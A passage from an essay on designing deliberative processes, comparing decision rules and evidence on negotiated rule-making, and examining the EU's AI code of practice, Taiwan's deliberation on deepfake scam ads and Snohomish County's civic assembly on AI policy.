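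Agreement is easier to reach when a text passes unless somebody objects, because members can dislike it and still let it pass. International standards bodies work this way, defining consensus partly as the "absence of sustained opposition" to important points. But this rule treats silence as consent, which disadvantages members who find it difficult to speak up. It also gives the moderator more influence, since she must judge whether an objection is serious enough to stop the text.

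Under a majority rule, no single member can block a decision, but the police, the ambulance service, the company, the heart patients and the union could approve a trial over the objections of the three groups most exposed to a misjudged call. The city could reduce this danger by requiring two majorities, one of the whole table and one of those three groups.

Majority rule can also shorten the discussion. In *Inside the Jury* (1983), the psychologists Reid Hastie, Steven Penrod and Nancy Pennington compared 69 mock juries that needed twelve, ten or eight of twelve votes to reach a verdict. Juries that didn't need unanimity tended to stop soon after they had enough votes, and jurors in the minority participated less. The jurors had nothing to trade, so we can learn little from the experiment about the concessions a holdout can demand at a round table.

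Nobody can block a ranking, but whoever writes the options can influence it. For example, in a citizen panel of 40, 24 people might want a trial and 16 might want more call-takers. If the convener lists a six-month trial and a one-year trial separately, the 24 might split 13 to 11, and hiring more call-takers would get the most first choices, with 16. The council should therefore ask for the full rankings, which would show that 24 people prefer either trial to no trial.

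A report with dissents suits disputes about values, such as whether a machine should rank calls at all. No single member can block it, but members also have less reason to compromise, and the council can quote whichever passage it likes. Dissenters should write their own paragraphs, because summaries, including those by AI, can omit rare objections.

For the city's round table, I would be wary of any rule that leaves it with nothing if one member refuses.

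A round table could aim for a text that nobody blocks, and agree at its first meeting to publish a report with dissents if it cannot produce one. A participant who rejected the text would then file a signed objection instead of causing the talks to collapse, and so could demand fewer concessions.

### The dispute over negotiated rule-making

Supporters of consensus often say it saves time and prevents lawsuits. American federal agencies have tested this through negotiated rule-making, in which an agency and the interested parties draft a regulation together before the agency publishes it for public comment. The talks on chlorine by-products in drinking water were one example. Philip Harter, a lawyer who had promoted the method since the early 1980s, expected that parties who had helped write a rule would have little reason to challenge it in court.

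Cary Coglianese checked these promises in *Assessing Consensus* (1997). The EPA's twelve completed negotiated rules had taken about 1,010 days on average, roughly three months less than the average of about 1,110 days for its rules in general. Opponents had challenged six of the twelve in court. Coglianese found that about a quarter of all EPA rules, and about a third of significant ones, ended in litigation. Officials often said the figure was four in five, which would have made the negotiated rules' record look good.

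Twelve rules are too few to show that negotiation causes lawsuits. If each rule had a one-in-three chance of being challenged in court, six or more would be challenged about 18 per cent of the time. But the figures also don't support the claim that negotiation prevents lawsuits.

Harter replied in *Assessing the Assessors* (2000) that Coglianese had counted rules and delays that did not belong in the comparison. By Harter's calculation, negotiated rules took about 750 days, a third less time than ordinary ones. He also argued that most of the lawsuits did not challenge what the negotiators had agreed on.

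Part of this dispute is about whether to count negotiations that failed to produce a consensus. Leaving them out makes sense for estimating how long a successful negotiation takes, but a city deciding whether to start one should include them, because it cannot know in advance whether its own will succeed. Neither calculation accounts for how agencies chose which rules to negotiate. They had good reason to pick subjects on which a deal looked possible, and those rules might have been finished faster than others even without negotiation.

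For *Regulatory Negotiation versus Conventional Rule Making* (2000), Laura Langbein and Cornelius Kerwin interviewed participants in eight negotiated EPA rules and six comparable conventional ones. Those who had negotiated were more satisfied with the final rule and said they had learned more. The study did not find that negotiated rules attracted fewer lawsuits. People who have spent months on a text may also judge it more favorably for that reason, and interviews cannot easily separate this effect from the quality of the text.

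The city therefore has some reason to seek agreement, because the members would learn from the process and could reach terms they can live with. It should not count on a faster decision or on avoiding lawsuits.

### Better decisions, acceptance and adoption

The agreed conditions might make the emergency service safer, the groups might accept them, and the council might adopt them, but any one of these can happen without the others. For example, the council could ignore conditions that would have saved the life of a caller who whispers, or adopt conditions that everybody likes but that do nothing to help her.

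Langbein and Kerwin mainly measured acceptance among participants. Thomas Beierle and Jerry Cayford looked at a wider set of results in *Democracy in Practice* (2002). They scored 239 published cases of public participation in American environmental decisions on five goals: bringing public values into decisions, improving the decisions' quality, resolving conflict, building trust and educating the public. Intensive processes such as mediation generally did better than hearings. A responsive agency and motivated participants mattered more than how difficult the issue was at the outset.

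This is encouraging, but some of the intensive groups reached agreement by leaving people out or avoiding hard issues. Researchers are also more likely to write up a process that produced something interesting. A case study that ends soon after the last meeting can show whether participants trusted one another, but not whether the agency kept to the agreement five years later.

*Cherry-Picking Participation* (Joan Font, Graham Smith and colleagues, 2018) studies adoption more directly, following 571 proposals from local participation processes in Spain. Authorities were more likely to carry out proposals that cost little, did not challenge existing policy and had support inside the town hall. Better-designed processes also helped. The share of adopted proposals is therefore a poor measure of influence. A council could accept nine cheap recommendations out of ten and reject the only one that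 would have changed its contract with the company.

Leighninger (2026) writes in *What Makes Deliberative Democracy Actually Move Policy* that even excellent processes often lead to no action. He finds that officials follow through more often when they promised beforehand to vote on the recommendations or respond by a certain date. He also thinks recommendations need support from many residents who were not in the room, since politicians answer to all voters, not only to a panel. A city could help build this support by inviting public comments on the issue while the round table is still meeting.

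Timing is another obstacle. Leighninger answers critics who call deliberation slow by pointing out that citizens can usually make up their minds after a few months of organising and a few days of talk, while legislation takes much longer. By the time of the final vote, the public may have lost interest and the council's members may have changed. He proposes making deliberation a regular part of the political calendar, as Oregon does with citizen panels that review ballot measures. Voters who merely knew about those panels became more confident that they could influence politics.

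His article draws on experience and case comparisons, which can't rule out that officials make promises mainly when they already expect to like the result. Its publisher, the National Civic League, also runs the programme that organised the assembly in Snohomish County.

### The EU's code for general-purpose AI

The EU's AI Act puts duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, such as the LLMs behind chatbots. A voluntary code of practice explains how to meet those duties. The European Commission's AI Office supervised the drafting of the code. It called for participants in summer 2024 and admitted nearly 1,000, including AI companies, academics, rights holders and civil society groups.

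Because a thousand people could not negotiate a text line by line, the AI Office divided them into four working groups under independent chairs and vice-chairs, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Participants commented in writing and at meetings. The chairs decided what to change and published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. This resembles a mediator's single-text procedure, except that the participants never had to approve the result.

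No participant had a veto in the discussions, but the companies could refuse to sign the code. A civil society group could only protest or leave, as Reporters Without Borders did in March 2025. The companies' power was limited because the Act allowed the Commission to impose common rules if no adequate code was ready by August 2025.

The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that AI companies had received separate workshops with the chairs, while most other participants got only crowded meetings. There is a case for consulting companies separately about technical feasibility. But if only one side gets such meetings, the others cannot respond to what it says. Publishing notes of each workshop would have met part of the objection.

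Several civil society groups also objected to changes in the list of risks. The third draft moved large-scale illegal discrimination from the risks that signatories had to assess to a list of risks for them to consider. Companies complained that the drafts demanded more than the Act did. The code has no section of signed dissents, so readers cannot learn from it which objections were rejected or who made them.

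The final text appeared on 10 July 2025, more than two months late, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models. It requires their providers to assess four named risks: loss of control over AI, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Providers must also look for other serious risks, including risks to fundamental rights.

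The Commission and the member states endorsed the code within a month. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and others signed it. Meta refused, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The legal duties took effect in August 2025, and under the Act the Commission could enforce them with fines from August 2026. Of the three AI cases here, this one has the clearest route from discussion to decision, because the Act provided for the code before anyone met. That route is not evidence that the code makes AI safer, or that the participants who lost regard it as fair.

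### Taiwan's deliberation on scam advertisements

In 2024, scammers in Taiwan were using AI to imitate well-known people, including Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, in online advertisements. Audrey Tang, then the digital minister, wanted to respond without censorship. As Tang describes it, the ministry texted 200,000 random numbers to ask what to do, then chose 447 people to resemble the population and put them at tables of ten. An idea went forward only if its author could convince the other nine people at the table.

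The 447 participants met in 44 virtual rooms, and software combined their proposals the same day, according to Tang's website, *Cyber Ambassador Taiwan*. The process produced three measures: labelling unsigned advertisements as probable scams, making platforms liable for losses from deepfakes, and slowing the services of platforms that refused to comply. About 85 per cent of participants agreed.

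In an interview on archive.tw (2025), Tang says that the deliberation took place in March and that parliament, where no party had a majority, passed a law on digital signatures in May and one against fraud in July. Few legislatures move that fast, which suggests that officials had already prepared much of the legislation. The deliberation may still have settled disputed clauses or shown the parties that voters would support making platforms pay. Distinguishing between these possibilities would require comparing the bills from before and after March.

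The narrow question probably helped. Participedia's *When AI Meets Governance* describes two workshops on generative AI that Taiwan's digital ministry had also commissioned in 2023. Most participants had a professional background in technology, and the six topics ranged from copyright to education. The results were correspondingly broad, such as more training for workers and clearer rules for industry, and these are harder for a legislator to act on than a specific proposal like "make platforms liable for these losses".

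The government has since used the fraud law, fining Meta one million Taiwan dollars in May 2025 over Facebook advertisements that did not fully disclose who had commissioned and paid for them. Tang said in August 2025 that deepfake advertising had essentially disappeared from Taiwan, but Tang convened the process and is therefore not the best judge of its success. Tang also says that the ministry now holds an assembly for each category of AI risk, with the people harmed by AI systems in that category. If so, the ministry has moved from sampling the population towards selecting participants by affected interest, and has made deliberation routine, as Leighninger recommends.

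### The civic assembly in Snohomish County

Snohomish County, north of Seattle, has more than 870,000 residents. Its emergency call centre already uses an AI tool called Cora, which helps the people answering calls decide what to ask. KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) reports that this surprised members of the county's civic assembly on AI. One member, looking at the list of AI tools already in use, wondered why the county had invited them at all.

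The county council voted 3 to 1 in July 2025 to hold the assembly. Civic Genius, the National Civic League's programme, posted 15,000 letters and delivered about 250 more by hand to social service organisations and care providers, to reach people without a permanent address. Organisers usually speak of 40 residents, but *A New Way to Hear from the Public*, an article sponsored by a company whose chief executive spoke at the assembly, adds that 32 came on the first day and 29 took part in the final decisions. The residents met over three weekends in May and June 2026 and received 500 dollars each.

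The members voted anonymously on their phones, and a recommendation needed 80 per cent to pass. With 29 people voting, that meant 24 votes, so any six could block a proposal. One proposal was that the county should use AI as a tool for employees and not to replace a whole department or type of job. It received 79 per cent, which would be 23 votes, one short. The three people who had dropped out could have changed the result.

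The assembly passed 35 of more than 50 recommendations. Its report also lists those that received between 50 and 80 per cent as having "broad support", so the council can see that the proposal on jobs nearly passed. Listing them softens the effect of the threshold and has no drawback.

The members agreed unanimously on only one recommendation, that the county should use AI only where it is the best solution after weighing things such as the scale of the problem. A council could adopt that recommendation without changing any of its contracts. Others with over 95 per cent support would require the county to tell residents at once when they are dealing with an AI system, and to have an employee check any algorithmic result that harms a resident, with a right of appeal. The members found it harder to agree on exact limits. When one group proposed that the county stop using any system with an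 error rate above 15 per cent, others wanted a limit nearer 5 per cent.

Two decisions by the organisers and the county affected what the members could recommend. The facilitators kept returning to the question the council had asked, which left little time for the environmental effects of data centres. Several members wrote recommendations on these effects in their own time, which the facilitators eventually agreed to add as an appendix. The county executive also kept its staff away to protect the assembly's independence. That may have prevented officials from steering the group, but it also stopped members from asking the people who would carry out their recommendations what was feasible. Staff could have answered questions in public and then left, as experts do at a citizens' jury.

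Richmond (2026) writes in *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI* that members presented the report on 8 July 2026 and the council formally recognised their work. Councilmember Jared Mead had already told Sanford (2026), for *Citizens work together to come up with their county's AI policies*, that the council probably could not adopt everything, but that it would be disappointing if the recommendations were just filed away. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, which announces a 2 November event where Mead was to speak, mentions the 35 recommendations but no measure the council had adopted. The event came less than four months after the presentation, which is a short time for passing a local law, so the absence of a reported measure does not yet count as a failure.

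In June the council paused data centre development for at least six months (Richmond, 2026, *Snohomish County Council approves emergency data center moratorium*). It made this decision before it received the assembly's report, and nothing in the timing shows that the members' environmental appendix influenced it.

### Tying results to decisions

The least a council can promise is to receive a report. The National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* says only that the council in Snohomish would "formally receive" the recommendations. Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government* says that the council also agreed to respond, and The Herald's *Help the county write rules for AI’s robots* (2026) says that it was expected to explain which proposals it would carry out and why. None of the three gives a deadline, and without one it is hard to tell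 when a council has broken its promise.

Decision-makers can also promise too much. President Emmanuel Macron told the French citizens' convention on climate that its proposals would go "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or directly into regulations. He immediately rejected three of the convention's 149 proposals, and ministers and parliament weakened or dropped many others. In early 2021 the members rated the government's response about 3 out of 10 on average. A council should promise only what it controls. In the emergency-call case, it could promise a public vote on each recommendation within 90 days and agree not to sign the contract before then.

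Decision-makers find it harder to quietly ignore a recommendation when they have to give reasons. The German-speaking community of Belgium has had a permanent system of citizens' assemblies since 2019. Its parliament discusses each assembly's recommendations with the citizens in public, and must explain any it does not intend to carry out. A useful explanation gives people something to check, which "too expensive" does not. If the explanation is that "a person on every silent call would require four more posts, and the budget has money for two", the union can dispute the figure or propose a cheaper version.

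Answering 35 recommendations under this duty takes staff time, and officials may learn to write polite refusals that nobody can argue with. They may also prefer to accept a vague version of a proposal, since they don't have to defend an acceptance. The city could ask the round table to mark its five most important conditions and require full reasons only for those.

Follow-up meetings deal with commitments that officials accept and then forget. In the Belgian system, citizens and politicians meet again within about a year to discuss what has happened. For the call-ranking software, a meeting after six months would be better, because the supplier might have updated the system several times by then. The council would have to pay the members for this meeting too, and send them each caller group's waiting times beforehand.

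All three devices plausibly help, but most of the evidence compares governments that chose to use them with governments that did not. A council that promises to respond may have been more interested in the result to begin with. To separate the effect of the devices from the effect of prior interest, a national government or a foundation could pay for citizen panels in about 60 cities and choose half of the cities at random to have a binding duty to vote, give reasons and hold a follow-up meeting. If cities normally adopt 30 per cent of recommendations, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between cities, a trial of that size would have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 45 per cent.

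Before each panel met, the council would deposit a sealed list of what it already planned to do, and adopting a recommendation from that list would not count as influence. Because panels that expect a serious answer might ask for less, outside experts would rate every recommendation for cost and for how much it departed from existing policy, without knowing which cities had the duty. Two years later, the researchers would check contracts and budgets for what the cities had changed. They would also ask a sample of residents, including those who had lost the argument, whether they accepted the decision. In cities with call-ranking software, they would compare how long people who whisper or stammer had to wait.
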